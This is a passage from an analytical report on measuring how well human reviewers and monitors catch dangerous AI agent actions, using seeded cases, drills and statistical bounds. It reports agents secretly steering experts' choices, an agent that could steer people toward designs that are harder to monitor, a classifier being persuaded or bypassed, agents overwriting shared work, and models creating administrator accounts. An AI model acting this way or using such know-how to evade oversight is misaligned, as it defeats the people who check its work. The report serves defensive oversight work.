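where n is the number of harmless cases for each dangerous one and r is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The company has 119 harmless flags for each dangerous one. A reviewer with the current team's ability who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, and counted every mistake equally, would have a c of about 1.9. That reviewer would catch only about 7 of the 30 dangerous flags. A reviewer who thought a miss was 119 times as bad would catch about 27 and escalate about 380 harmless flags.

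The current reviewers behave as if a miss were roughly 44 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio nobody at the company chose. A manager who praises a low rate of needless escalations in effect lowers this ratio, and reviewers who respond sensibly will miss more dangerous flags.

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The testers may have grown tired, or they may have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing 50 of them. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the other testers from the start, since people who click through quickly get there sooner.

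The company can't tell from this when its own reviewers will begin to tire. At five flags an hour, a reviewer reaches the fiftieth flag ten hours into a 12-hour shift, while a coding session can produce 50 prompts much faster. Shorter shifts would help if the decline comes from hours of work, but not if it comes from the number of harmless cases.

Time pressure is harder to assess because the available figures describe the pressure and not its effect on errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time "idly waiting for human input". A reviewer who takes an extra minute visibly holds up the work. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more batches of code changes, although the teams that chose it may have differed in other ways.

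Pistillo and colleagues think the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers either to rubber-stamp it or to hand the reviewing to more AI agents. They cite an AI developer's admission that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand". This is a credible account of the incentives, but to learn how much time pressure harms review, a company would have to vary the time reviewers have and count the errors they miss.

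### Wrong advice and experienced reviewers

Automation bias can occur without time pressure, and professional skill may not prevent it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which 50 professional mammography readers interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on an image. The six most skilled readers were significantly less likely to detect difficult cancers when they used the software.

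The readers may have done worse because they took the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was there. But there were only six of them, and if the researchers chose them for their good results without the software, some of the drop could be because those results were partly luck. The invented company faces a similar danger. If the monitor highlights one command in the log, a good reviewer may judge that command correctly but miss the stray password three lines above it.

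Human reviewers can also introduce errors and bias. As evidence, Gaube and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen, whose 2019 experiment concerned pretrial decisions. A company should therefore count the correct outputs that reviewers make wrong as well as the errors they catch.

Asking reviewers whether the AI system influenced them is unlikely to reveal whether it did. The Transmitter describes another experiment, without AI, in which researchers gave property agents and undergraduates listings with altered prices. The listed prices influenced the agents' valuations as heavily as the students', even though the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted the influence, but most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement. The company could learn more by showing different reviewers the same case with different monitor scores.

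Errors are harder still to notice when people see only the result. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and had AI agents trade real goods for them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the average price was $18.63 when Opus, the stronger of two models, represented both sides, and $24.18 when Opus sold to a buyer represented by Haiku, the weaker model. Yet people with Haiku agents rated their deals about as fair (4.06) as people with Opus agents did (4.05).

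Nobody had asked these employees to look for errors, and they had no better price to compare each deal with. Anthropic also chose its own staff because they were unusually willing to let AI play an influential role in their lives. Even so, people who oversee AI agents are often in a similar position. If they can see that an agent finished its task but not what a better agent would have done, they have little chance of noticing poor work.

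### Agents with a hidden preference

The people in these experiments faced mistakes, weak tools or prompts they barely read, but an AI agent could also steer a reviewer on purpose. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of Anthropic studied how AI agents affect experts' research decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, each person's agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

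How alarming this is depends on how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent. Pistillo and colleagues don't give this baseline, nor the number of participants or options. Suppose the agent persuades a certain share of those who would have chosen something else, and puts nobody off. Then

0.86 = baseline + (1 − baseline) × share persuaded.

| Would have chosen the option anyway | Share of the others whom the agent persuaded |
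|---|---|
| 33% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 80% | 30% |

We can't tell from the 86% alone how many people the agents persuaded. If the two options were equally attractive, the agents changed the minds of nearly three-quarters of the people they needed to persuade, but they changed far fewer minds if the favoured option was already popular.

The figure also isn't an error rate, because a research decision often has several defensible answers, and a person who takes advice between two equally good options hasn't missed an error. A test of error detection would need agents that favour an option known to be worse. But influence over close decisions can still matter if an agent can affect many of them. An agent trying to reduce monitoring could recommend the design that is slightly harder to monitor every time, and each choice would look reasonable to the person approving it.

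Pistillo and colleagues use the result to argue that a decision a person formally approved may not really be that person's decision. They cite Aghion and Tirole's 1997 economic research on formal and real authority in organisations. People with the formal power to decide tend to ratify the proposals of whoever prepared the options. If the same is true when AI agents prepare the options, shorter shifts and more rest for reviewers won't solve the problem, because an attentive person can also be persuaded.

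### What can improve review

Sending reviewers fewer harmless cases can help them catch more dangerous ones. Suppose the company adds a filter that removes 90% of its harmless flags, so that dangerous ones make up about 1 in 13 of the remainder. The reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible would now catch about 18 of the 30 dangerous flags instead of 7, with no gain in ability. If the filter also wrongly removed 3 dangerous flags, the reviewer would still catch about 16. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the harmless flags that get through the filter are likely to be the hardest to judge.

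Such filtering can let more dangerous actions through, as it did with Anthropic's classifier. In the March version, a quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents (about 850). A slower second stage re-examined the blocked actions and reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% (about 40). But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

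The information a reviewer gets also affects how well it catches errors, at least when the reviewer is a model. Anthropic's classifier did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the output of its tools, so the company removed both to keep the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. When the classifier saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to show it the user's messages and the agent's actions.

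In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated an instruction such as "clean up the PR" (a batch of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite shared work. After outside testers from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic gave it more information about the surrounding system, such as whether a code repository was public. This reduced its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

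Software made these gains, and people may not benefit in the same way. The results still suggest an arrangement worth trying with the company's reviewers. Reviewers would see the user's request beside the command and answer whether the request covers it. They would see the agent's explanation only after making this first judgement.

A third approach is to ask people for fewer but larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points when agents carry out long chains of actions. Approving a plan might be a good point for such a decision, since Claude Code's users reject so many plans. However, someone reviewing a plan can't see that the agent will find and use a password halfway through the job.

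The *Consensus* also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible only if the evidence of reliability doesn't come from the approvals. Anthropic's testers approved nearly every dangerous command, so their approvals would have given an agent an excellent record.

Human review does sometimes stop real harm. Some of the 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test came from sessions in which an employee had refused to allow them. These refusals show that attentive people can catch an agent's errors, but not how often they do, because Anthropic built the test set partly from successful refusals. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and says its classifier is no substitute for careful human review of those changes. It has not published how often people who review that carefully catch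 errors.

### What a realistic test has to reproduce

A company that tests its own reviewers should keep the conditions under which people missed errors in these experiments:

- Competing work. Anthropic's testers were busy coding when the dangerous command appeared. If the company's reviewers write reports between flags, they should also write them during the test.
- Rare danger. If every third flag is dangerous, reviewers will expect danger and object more readily. Even one planted case a day would double the company's usual rate, and it would take 29 days to collect the 29 cases needed to support a 10% limit on misses.
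- The end of the shift. Dangerous cases should come both early and late, and on busy days as well as quiet ones, so that the company can separate the effect of long hours from that of many harmless flags.
- Misleading help. In some cases the monitor should highlight the wrong command, or the agent should give a convincing reason for a dangerous one.
- The usual cost of objecting. If a pause normally holds up a customer's project and annoys the incident lead, it should do so in the test.
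- Dangers that don't look dangerous. A command that deletes a database is easy to recognise. The test also needs ordinary commands that would be fine if the user had authorised them.
- Harmless cases with known answers. Without them the company can't calculate false alarms, and so can't tell poor judgement from reluctance.

Reviewers also shouldn't be able to recognise the test cases. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. If the company's reviewers catch 90% of planted cases but later say they guessed which ones were planted, the company should expect a lower rate on an ordinary night.

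## Testing reviewers with seeded cases

A seeded case is a known problem that testers place among real work to see whether reviewers catch it. Because the testers wrote the case, they know the right answer and can count misses that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Running the test

The invented company would take these steps in order:

1. Fix the pass mark. The company's specification already has one: reviewers may miss at most 10% of dangerous flags and escalate at most 10% of harmless ones. Before the test starts, the company also writes down how many cases it will use and what counts as a catch. A reviewer who pauses the run within the 16-minute deadline has caught the case. One who adds a worried comment and closes the flag has not.
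2. Write the dangerous cases. Testers copy the log of a real, harmless run and change one thing, such as adding an upload to an outside address. The run is only a copy, so a miss does no damage. An experienced colleague who won't take the test then judges each case from the full log, without seeing the intended answer. If the colleague disagrees with the testers, they rewrite the case or drop it.
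3. Write harmless versions of the same cases. In one, the user asked for the upload. In another, the address belongs to the company. A reviewer who stops all three versions has learned to recognise uploads, not dangerous uploads.
4. Hide the cases in normal work. They arrive through the usual queue, in the usual format, at random times on every shift. One dangerous case and two harmless ones a day, among 120 real flags, would give 60 dangerous and 120 harmless cases in 60 days.
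5. Score misses and wrongful stops. The testers reveal a case only after the reviewer has acted, and tell the incident lead at once so that nobody starts a real investigation.
6. Have someone outside the team check the result. This person reads the cases, recounts the scores and asks about any case that the testers dropped after seeing how reviewers did.

The last step should also cover earlier attempts. A team that should fail has about a 5% chance of passing a well-designed test by luck. If it takes the test five times and reports only the best result, that chance rises to more than 20%.

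### Fictitious weapons and laboratory samples

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, does something similar every day with a system called Threat Image Projection. The system adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how TSA used the results. Its report *Aviation Security* (2016) describes monthly checks at each airport, with extra training for any screener who falls below a target that TSA keeps secret. TSA headquarters also used the results to check the pictures. It might replace a picture that nearly everyone spotted with a harder one, and it reconsidered pictures that screeners often missed, in case they were unrealistically difficult.

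Changing the pictures keeps the test useful but makes its results harder to compare over time. If the detection rate falls from 90% to 85%, the screeners may have got worse or the pictures may have got harder. The invented company would have the same problem if it kept replacing its easy cases. It could keep a small set of cases unchanged and show them only to reviewers who have not seen them before.

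GAO's main criticism was that the data were incomplete. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results at all. Some new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, so TSA had switched off the projection on them for long periods. Some older machines couldn't send results automatically, and staff didn't always send them by hand. TSA had no procedure for identifying airports that hadn't reported results, and did not look for national trends in the data it had.

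TSA responded to these criticisms by issuing new instructions in October 2016 and began listing the airports with missing data every month. GAO has closed all its recommendations as implemented. After analysing several months of results, TSA concluded in 2017 that the projected images help keep screeners vigilant but are of little use for designing training, because they appear at random. The programme shows that an organisation can seed cases into live work on a large scale, but outsiders can't tell from it how well screeners detect weapons, because GAO withheld the scores over concerns about their sensitivity and reliability.

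Clinical laboratories provide another precedent. According to Pistillo and colleagues, US laboratories must process samples whose results are known but withheld from them alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions, so a laboratory can't just skip the test when it is busy. However, the right answer is easier to establish for a blood sample than for an agent's command, which is why the company needs the experienced colleague in step 2.

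#### Who runs the test and who marks it

In a separate TSA programme, local staff ran roughly 6,500 tests a year in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

The likely reason is that screeners had recognised some of the testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had difficulty finding testers the screeners wouldn't know. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the contractor's findings with local managers, which suggests that the people running a test can improve it once they know someone else will check their work.

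Outsiders are not always stricter, however. A contractor used to mark TSA's annual skills test. When TSA's own staff took over in 2010, pass rates dipped, and officials said this was because the staff marked less flexibly. The company should therefore give its outside checker a written marking scheme. Otherwise, a change in the miss rate could come from a change of marker.

### How many cases are enough

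Suppose that reviewers miss a share p of dangerous cases, and that whether they miss one case has no effect on the next. The chance that they catch all of n cases is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a clean test:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the source of the 29 and 2,995 cases given earlier for limits of 10% and 0.1%. The table adds a 1% limit and the time each test would take at one dangerous case a day.

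| Limit on the miss rate | Dangerous cases needed, with no misses | Time at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 month |
| 1% | 299 | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | More than 8 years |

Testing with seeded cases would take too long to confirm that a reviewer misses no more than one case in a thousand. If the company can't tolerate a higher miss rate for some action, it should not rely on a reviewer to stop that action. It could instead remove the agent's permission to take it.

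Most tests will include some misses. Suppose that the company's reviewers miss 3 of the 60 dangerous cases. This is an observed rate of 5%, which looks like a comfortable pass against a limit of 10%. But a team that really misses 10% would miss three or fewer of 60 cases about 14% of the time. To find the upper bound, the company looks for the miss rate at which three or fewer misses would have only a 5% chance:

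(1 − p)^60 + 60p(1 − p)^59 + 1,770p²(1 − p)^58 + 34,220p³(1 − p)^57 = 0.05.

The four terms are the chances of zero, one, two and three misses. The solution is about 12.4%, so the reviewers have not met the 10% limit. They would also have narrowly failed with two misses, but with one miss the bound would have been 7.7% and they would have passed.

A small test also fails good reviewers too often. Under each design in the next table, a team that misses 10% of dangerous cases has only about a 5% chance of passing, but a better team's chance of passing differs greatly between designs.

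| Dangerous cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing for a team that misses 5% | Chance of passing for a team that misses 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 179 | 11 | 81% | Over 99% |

With 29 cases, a team that misses half as many cases as the limit allows would fail the test more than three times in four. The company might then retrain reviewers who already meet the limit, or conclude that the test is worthless. If it expects its reviewers to miss about 5% of cases, it should plan for about 179 cases and six months of testing.

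The company also has to choose the type of bound before the test. The figures above use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side that matters for safety. Srivastava's worked example instead uses two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end. With a two-sided interval, 29 clean cases give an upper bound of 11.9%, and the company would need 36 to support a 10% limit. Either choice is defensible, provided the company doesn't switch to the more favourable one after the test.

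#### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the cases as independent, but near-copies are not. If the testers write ten versions of each of six scenarios, a reviewer who recognises a scenario once will probably recognise it every time. The 60 cases then provide little more information than six would.

Pooling the reviewers' results can also hide large differences between them. If the company's five reviewers split the 60 cases equally, each reviews 12. One reviewer could account for all three misses, which would be a miss rate of 25% for that person and 5% for the team. Twelve cases are too few to conclude that this reviewer performs poorly or that the others perform well, since even a reviewer with no misses in 12 cases has an upper bound of 22% on their miss rate. The company can use individual results to decide whom to observe more closely, but it needs more cases before it makes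 a claim about any one person.

### Withholding credit until the test

R-BED, which Srivastava proposed in November 2026, uses four levels to distinguish a review step that is well described from one that has been measured. A control has to meet the lower levels before it can reach a higher one.

| Level | What the company has to show | Evidence from the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The control exists, and there is a record of it | The review policy and the duty roster |
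| Designed | Someone has reviewed the design, the AI system cannot get around the control, and the control fails safely | A design review, which confirms that agents cannot close flags and that unanswered flags pause the run |
| Observed | Measured performance under realistic failures meets thresholds fixed in advance, even at the unfavourable end of the uncertainty range | A seeded test with an upper bound below 10% |
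| Verified | An independent party has checked the evidence | Confirmation from an internal audit department or an outside tester |

After 3 misses in 60 cases, the company's review step would stay at "designed", even though the company has measured it.

Srivastava gives credit for human oversight only on the basis of results from seeded errors at a realistic workload. Reviewers must catch enough of the errors, avoid approving too many recommendations that the testers know to be wrong, and leave enough correct recommendations alone. Srivastava also considers speed, workload, authority to act and the independence of the measurement.

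The claim is supported if every criterion holds at the unfavourable end of its range. It is refuted if an observed rate misses its threshold or if the reviewer lacks the power to intervene. Otherwise it is unresolved, and Srivastava does not allow a company to treat an unresolved claim as safe. The table applies these rules to the company's limit on misses, assuming all the other criteria hold.

| Misses in 60 dangerous cases | Observed rate | Upper bound above 10%? | Verdict |
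|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | No | Supported |
| 3 | 5% | Yes | Unresolved |
| 8 | 13.3% | Yes | Refuted |

The middle verdict is useful because it distinguishes poor reviewing from a test that was too small. After three misses, the company should test more cases, because it has no clear sign yet that its reviewers need retraining. It must set the larger total in advance and include the first 60 cases in it.

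R-BED has a separate scale for the independence of whoever produces the evidence, who can be the team that runs the system, a separate team under the same management, an independent department with its own reporting line, or an outside party with no commercial interest in the outcome. Only evidence from the last two can raise a control to "verified". A team can reach "observed" by measuring its own technical control, but Srivastava does not let a company rely on self-measured human oversight against severe or irreversible harm. Theft of customer records would count as such harm, so a test run by the reviewers' own supervisor wouldn't be enough for the head of operations to rely on their review.

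The ladder comes from one independent author and, like the rest of R-BED, has not been validated. R-BED's worked example is invented, and Srivastava leaves for future study the hypothesis that independent testers find failures that self-assessment misses. TSA's experience with its contractor supports this hypothesis, but for airport checkpoints rather than AI. The main argument for the ladder is the sound distinction, drawn earlier, between a well-designed procedure and one that reduces risk.

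### Testing the monitor and the people together

Testers can place a seeded case at different points in the chain. Putting it straight into the review queue shows how well reviewers judge the flags they receive. Testers can also put the dangerous command in an agent's log and leave the monitor to find it, which shows how often the monitor and reviewers together miss such commands.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed the second kind of test in November 2026 as part of a reporting standard for AI developers. The test measures the share of seeded flaws that neither the automated monitors nor the human reviewers identify. The flaws are spread across all the activity of a developer's AI agents, and one example is a code change that contains a back door.

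Suppose the invented company seeds 80 such flaws, and its monitor and reviewers do as well as in the earlier example. The monitor flags 60, and the reviewers catch 48 of those. The reviewers miss 20% of the flagged flaws, but 32 of the 80 seeded flaws go uncaught, so Pistillo and colleagues' measure is 40%.

The difference grows if reviewers read only some of the flags. If the company's reviewers had time for one flag in ten, they would see about 6 of the 60 flagged flaws and catch about 5. They would still miss about 20% of the flaws they saw, so a test of the review queue would show no change. But about 94% of the seeded flaws would go undetected. A developer with excellent reviewers but very few of them could report a good score on the first measure and a very poor one on the second.

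TSA once made the mistake this measure is meant to prevent. Its body scanners marked a suspicious area on a generic outline of the passenger, and an officer then had to find out what was there. In March 2014, GAO found that TSA had left the officers' ability out of its assessment of the scanners' overall performance, although the system depended on both the scanners and the officers.

The combined figure doesn't show where the chain failed, so the company should also report the results for each stage. In this example, the monitor missed 20 of the 32 flaws and the reviewers closed 12, so the monitor is the first thing to improve.

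Apollo has seeded failures into real agent activity to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after them. They want independent third parties or government assessors to examine what developers report. If governments want to compare developers, a shared set of flaws would be just as important, because otherwise a developer that wrote easy flaws would get the best score. At TSA, checkpoint tests used set scenarios at three levels of difficulty, but another team's tests differed from airport to airport, and GAO noted that this made performance difficult to compare.

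#### Seeding proposals for major decisions

Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model inside the company. Testers would seed flawed proposals from AI agents and measure what share the responsible managers override. A low share would suggest that the managers are merely approving what the agents recommend.

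This test would be harder to run than the one for flags. A company that makes 12 such decisions a year can't hide 29 flawed proposals among them, so it would need years to support even a 10% limit. Managers can also reject a proposal for reasons unrelated to the flaw. The company could avoid both problems by asking managers to judge past proposals, some with a seeded flaw, and to name the reason for each rejection. This would test their judgement but not their behaviour under the pressure of a real launch.

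### When the reviewer's screen hides the fault

Some seeded cases will show that no reviewer could have caught the problem. *VITAL*, the framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that developers must validate as part of the whole workflow. Under this framework, a company rates a system's risk before considering any controls, so it can't get a lower initial rating by pointing out that a person checks the output.

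For example, *VITAL* covers an assistant that compares designs for clinical trials. Its autonomy grade is 9 out of 10, which the framework multiplies by 1.5 for each of three concerns: its effects are difficult to reverse, its reasoning is difficult to inspect, and it could affect which patients are eligible. The result is

9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 30.4,

or "very high", even though people must approve the assumptions, the weightings and the final design. The multipliers are illustrative, but the order of work is sensible. If the company assumed from the start that human approval lowers the risk, it might decide that the approval step needed little testing.

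*VITAL* then has validators check whether the reviewer can still see and challenge a fault at the point where they are supposed to step in. Suppose an agent ranking hospitals for a trial correctly reads the trial's requirements and retrieves each hospital's past recruitment, but the information about current capacity gets lost between two components. The ranking looks plausible, so a reviewer who sees only the ranking has no reason to object. An approval gate can also come too early, which leaves the reviewer with little control over what the agent does afterwards.

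Testers should therefore seed some faults several steps before the review and record what was on the reviewer's screen. In the invented company, the screen shows the flagged command and the ten before it. If the decisive command in two of the three missed cases came earlier than that, those cases still count as misses, because a real agent would have got through in the same way, but the fix is to change the screen. In other misses, the reviewer may have seen the danger and hesitated, or decided correctly but acted too late, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

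### Suspicion, cost and unfamiliar dangers

Reviewers who recognise a seeded case may do better on it than they would in real work, so the company should ask them at the end of each shift which flags they thought were seeded. Seeded cases make up about 2.5% of the queue, so if six of the ten flags that reviewers name are seeded, reviewers can recognise them, and the testers need to find out how before they trust the result.

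Even perfectly disguised seeded cases can change reviewers' behaviour, because adding one a day doubles the number of dangerous flags they see. In the signal detection model used earlier, reviewers who catch 80% of dangerous flags would catch about 87% if they noticed the change and adjusted to it fully, without getting any better at telling dangerous flags from harmless ones.

This distortion matters less if the company never stops seeding, because the extra vigilance then becomes part of the safeguard. TSA similarly uses its projected weapons to keep screeners alert. The measured miss rate would hold only while the seeding continues, so a company that stops after a two-month test can expect its reviewers to do somewhat worse.

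Permanent seeding may lead a reviewer to dismiss a real alarm as "probably a test". The company can reduce this risk by requiring the same response to every case and by never revealing that a case was seeded until the reviewer has paused the run or closed the flag.

Tests also take up review time, which is scarce in the teams that most need testing. Srivastava concedes that measuring oversight with seeded errors is costly and that people can game it. At the invented company, reviewing three seeded cases a day takes 18 minutes, which adds 2.5% to the 12 hours of real work and lengthens the average wait by less than ten seconds. With 216 real flags a day, the same three cases would lengthen the wait by about four minutes, because the reviewers would have so little spare time. A company in that position needs more reviewers whether or not it tests them. Writing and checking good cases will probably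 take more time than reviewing them.

The most serious objection is that testers can seed only the dangers they have thought of. The statistical bound applies to the kinds of cases in the test, and it can't be extended to an agent that does something new. Suppose that one in five real dangerous actions is of a kind that nobody seeded. If reviewers miss 5% of the familiar kinds and all of the unfamiliar ones, their real miss rate is

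0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24,

nearly five times the rate in the test.

To learn how reviewers handle new dangers, the company needs different kinds of cases rather than more of the same. It could base some on incidents at other firms and ask people outside the team to write others. It could also keep one kind of danger out of all training and examples until the test, then compare the reviewers' first attempts at it with their results on familiar kinds. A large drop would suggest that reviewers may miss other new dangers, though a small drop would not prove that they can handle them. R-BED requires every failure and near miss to lead to at least one change in the evaluation, which keeps the set of cases growing, but only after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. The company can claim a miss rate below 10% only for the kinds of danger it has tested, and it should list those kinds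 beside the number.

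## Testing the escalation path with drills and incident records

A seeded case ends when the reviewer pauses the run or closes the flag, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer could reach the incident lead at 4 a.m., whether the lead would stop an important customer's project, or whether the agent would actually stop. Companies can test these later steps with drills, in which staff respond to a staged emergency while an observer records the times. They can also study real incidents, which test the same people and tools.

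### Five kinds of drill

| Drill | At the invented company | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | The reviewers, the lead and the head of operations talk through a data theft in a meeting room | Gaps in the escalation rule, such as two people who each expect the other to decide | How long anything takes |
| Unannounced call-out | A tester raises a flag at 4 a.m. on a Sunday that requires a call to the lead | Whether people answer, and how quickly | Whether the stop works |
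| Live stop | The lead stops a real agent that is doing harmless test work | How long the stop takes, and whether it is complete | Whether the lead would give the order in a real case |
| Surge drill | Testers add 50 flags to the queue within ten minutes | When waits exceed the time budget, and whether staff find the common cause | How often surges happen |
| Drill with something missing | The lead's phone is off, or the monitor has stopped working | Whether the deputy and the backup tools are good enough | What happens when something else is missing |

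The tabletop exercise should come first because it takes only an hour or two and can reveal that the person to be called lacks the authority to act, before anyone runs a drill to time the call. However, people in a meeting room tend to assume that phones, logins and stop buttons work, so a good result means only that the plan makes sense.

When a drill stops a live agent, the company should record the stop as the time of the agent's last action, which network and file logs show, rather than when the lead pressed the button. The agent may also have started other jobs or created accounts that outlast its run. When OpenAI cleaned up after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Testers can plant a similar account before a drill and see whether the team finds it.

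Pistillo and colleagues imagine a surge of 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 cases a week. At that rate the backlog would take nearly two years to clear, though they concede that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. Staff could also skip most of the reading if the flags have a common cause. If the 50 flags in the drill come from agents that read the same web page, the reviewer can confirm two or three and then ask the lead to stop every agent that read it. The drill tests whether the reviewer notices the pattern and whether the lead has a command that stops a whole group of agents.

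Srivastava wants companies to plan for a failure of the monitoring chain whenever the possible harm is severe. The invented company could make the monitor the missing tool in a drill by switching it off and timing how long it takes anyone to notice. It should first pause its agents or remove their access to customer records so that the drill doesn't leave real work unmonitored.

### What to time

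Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI developers report their "time-to-review-and-patch", the sum of three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to adequate mitigation.

The invented company's log has a separate timestamp for each step, so the company can also split the last lag into the time taken to decide and the time taken to carry out the stop. This gives four lags for each drill.

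| Lag | What a long delay may mean |
|---|---|
| Action to flag | The monitor reads the logs too late, or doesn't recognise the danger |
| Flag to review | The company has too few reviewers, or alerts go to people who are off duty |
| Review to decision | The reviewer lacks information, the rule is unclear, or people are afraid to stop the run |
| Decision to effective stop | The person lacks permission, or the stop command doesn't reach everything the agent started |

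Mitigation also involves more than stopping a run. If the lead stops an agent after 30 minutes but a password the agent found still works two days later, another agent can use it. The company should therefore measure how long it takes to repair the problem as well as how long it takes to stop the run.

An average response time can hide a failed drill. Suppose ten drills of the 60-minute data theft described earlier take 22, 24, 25, 27, 28, 30, 31, 34, 38 and 91 minutes from the agent's first dangerous action to the effective stop. The average is only 35 minutes, but in the slowest drill the data would have been gone about half an hour before the stop. The company should report that nine of the ten drills finished inside the time to harm, and then find out which lag delayed the other one.

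A drill in which nobody responds should stay in the total as a failure, even though it has no finishing time. If the observer leaves it out, the average improves and every remaining drill counts as a success.

### What ten successful drills prove

If all ten drills had finished in time, the company might be tempted to call its escalation path reliable. In a worked example with invented data, Srivastava calculates that ten successes in ten drills leave a 95% lower bound of only 69% on the success rate. This is a two-sided bound, as in the earlier discussion of seeded cases. With n drills and no failures, it is

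0.025^(1/n).

| Drills, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 5 months |
| 10 | 69% | 10 months |
| 17 | 80% | Nearly 1½ years |
| 36 | 90% | 3 years |
| 72 | 95% | 6 years |

If escalation fails in one of ten drills, the lower bound on its success rate falls to about 55%. The drills should also vary, as seeded cases should, because ten drills with the same lead on weekday afternoons are little evidence of how a deputy would respond on a Sunday night.

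Testing each link separately is cheaper, since a call-out takes a few minutes of two people's time, but the uncertainties accumulate. If detection, timely action and containment each succeed in ten tests out of ten, each has a lower bound of 69%. Multiplying the three gives

0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.33.

The company could then claim, with at least 85% confidence, only that the whole chain works a third of the time. Ten drills of the complete chain would support a much stronger claim than thirty drills of its parts.

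Drills are better at finding faults than at showing that the success rate is high. One failed call-out can reveal that the lead's phone silences unknown numbers at night, which the company can fix without calculating anything. In Srivastava's method, when a safeguard against severe harm fails a drill, staff must refer the failure to someone with more authority, and the company stops the system if no other barrier exists.

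### Multiplying the links

Srivastava divides the response to a dangerous action into detection, timely intervention and containment. Suppose that the invented company has improved its monitor, so that it now detects 90% of dangerous actions. Staff act in time on 80% of those, and the stop contains 95% of the ones they act on in time. The share that the company stops is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684,

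or 68.4%.

The links don't have to be independent for the product to be correct, but each rate must count only the cases that got through the previous link. The 80% has to come from dangerous actions that the monitor actually detected, including those it detected late. If testers hand the reviewer a clear case at the first moment of danger, they will probably measure a higher rate, which would make the product too high.

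The product also shows where an improvement would help most. Raising timely action from 80% to 90% would bring the total to 77%, while perfect containment would bring it only to 72%. If nobody acted in time, the total would be zero even with perfect detection.

#### When 68.4% stopped means 68.4% less harm

Stopping 68.4% of dangerous actions reduces harm by the same percentage only under certain conditions. Srivastava lists five, which come to this for the company:

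- Having the escalation path doesn't change how often agents take dangerous actions, or how bad the harm is when it happens.
- An action that the company contains does no harm.
- The actions that it fails to contain are as likely to do harm as they would be if the company had no escalation path.
- The company measured all its rates on the same kinds of action and under the same conditions, and nothing else would have detected or contained those actions.
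- Containment comes before the harm.

The first condition can easily fail. If engineers trust the escalation path, they may give agents wider permissions, which could increase the number of dangerous actions. If that number doubled, the company would suffer 2 × 0.316, or 63%, of the original harm. Harm would fall by only 37%, even though staff still stopped 68.4% of dangerous actions.

The third condition matters because some dangerous actions are much more harmful than others. Suppose agents take 1,000 dangerous actions, of which 500 would do harm if nobody intervened. The company stops 684 of the 1,000 in each row of the table.

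| Which actions the company stops | Harmful ones stopped | Others stopped | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even mix | 342 | 342 | 68.4% |
| Mostly the less serious ones | 250 | 434 | 50% |
| Mostly the harmful ones | 450 | 234 | 90% |

The middle row is a realistic worry. An agent that sends out a customer file in seconds does serious harm before staff can respond, while one that slowly tidies the wrong folder is easy to stop. The company should therefore estimate the product separately for each kind of harm.

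An average also hides poor performance during surges. If a burst of flags reduces timely action from 80% to 10%, the company stops only 8.6% of the dangerous actions during that burst. Srivastava warns that a response can lower the average loss without changing the worst case, because a common cause can exhaust the responders.

### The Hugging Face attack

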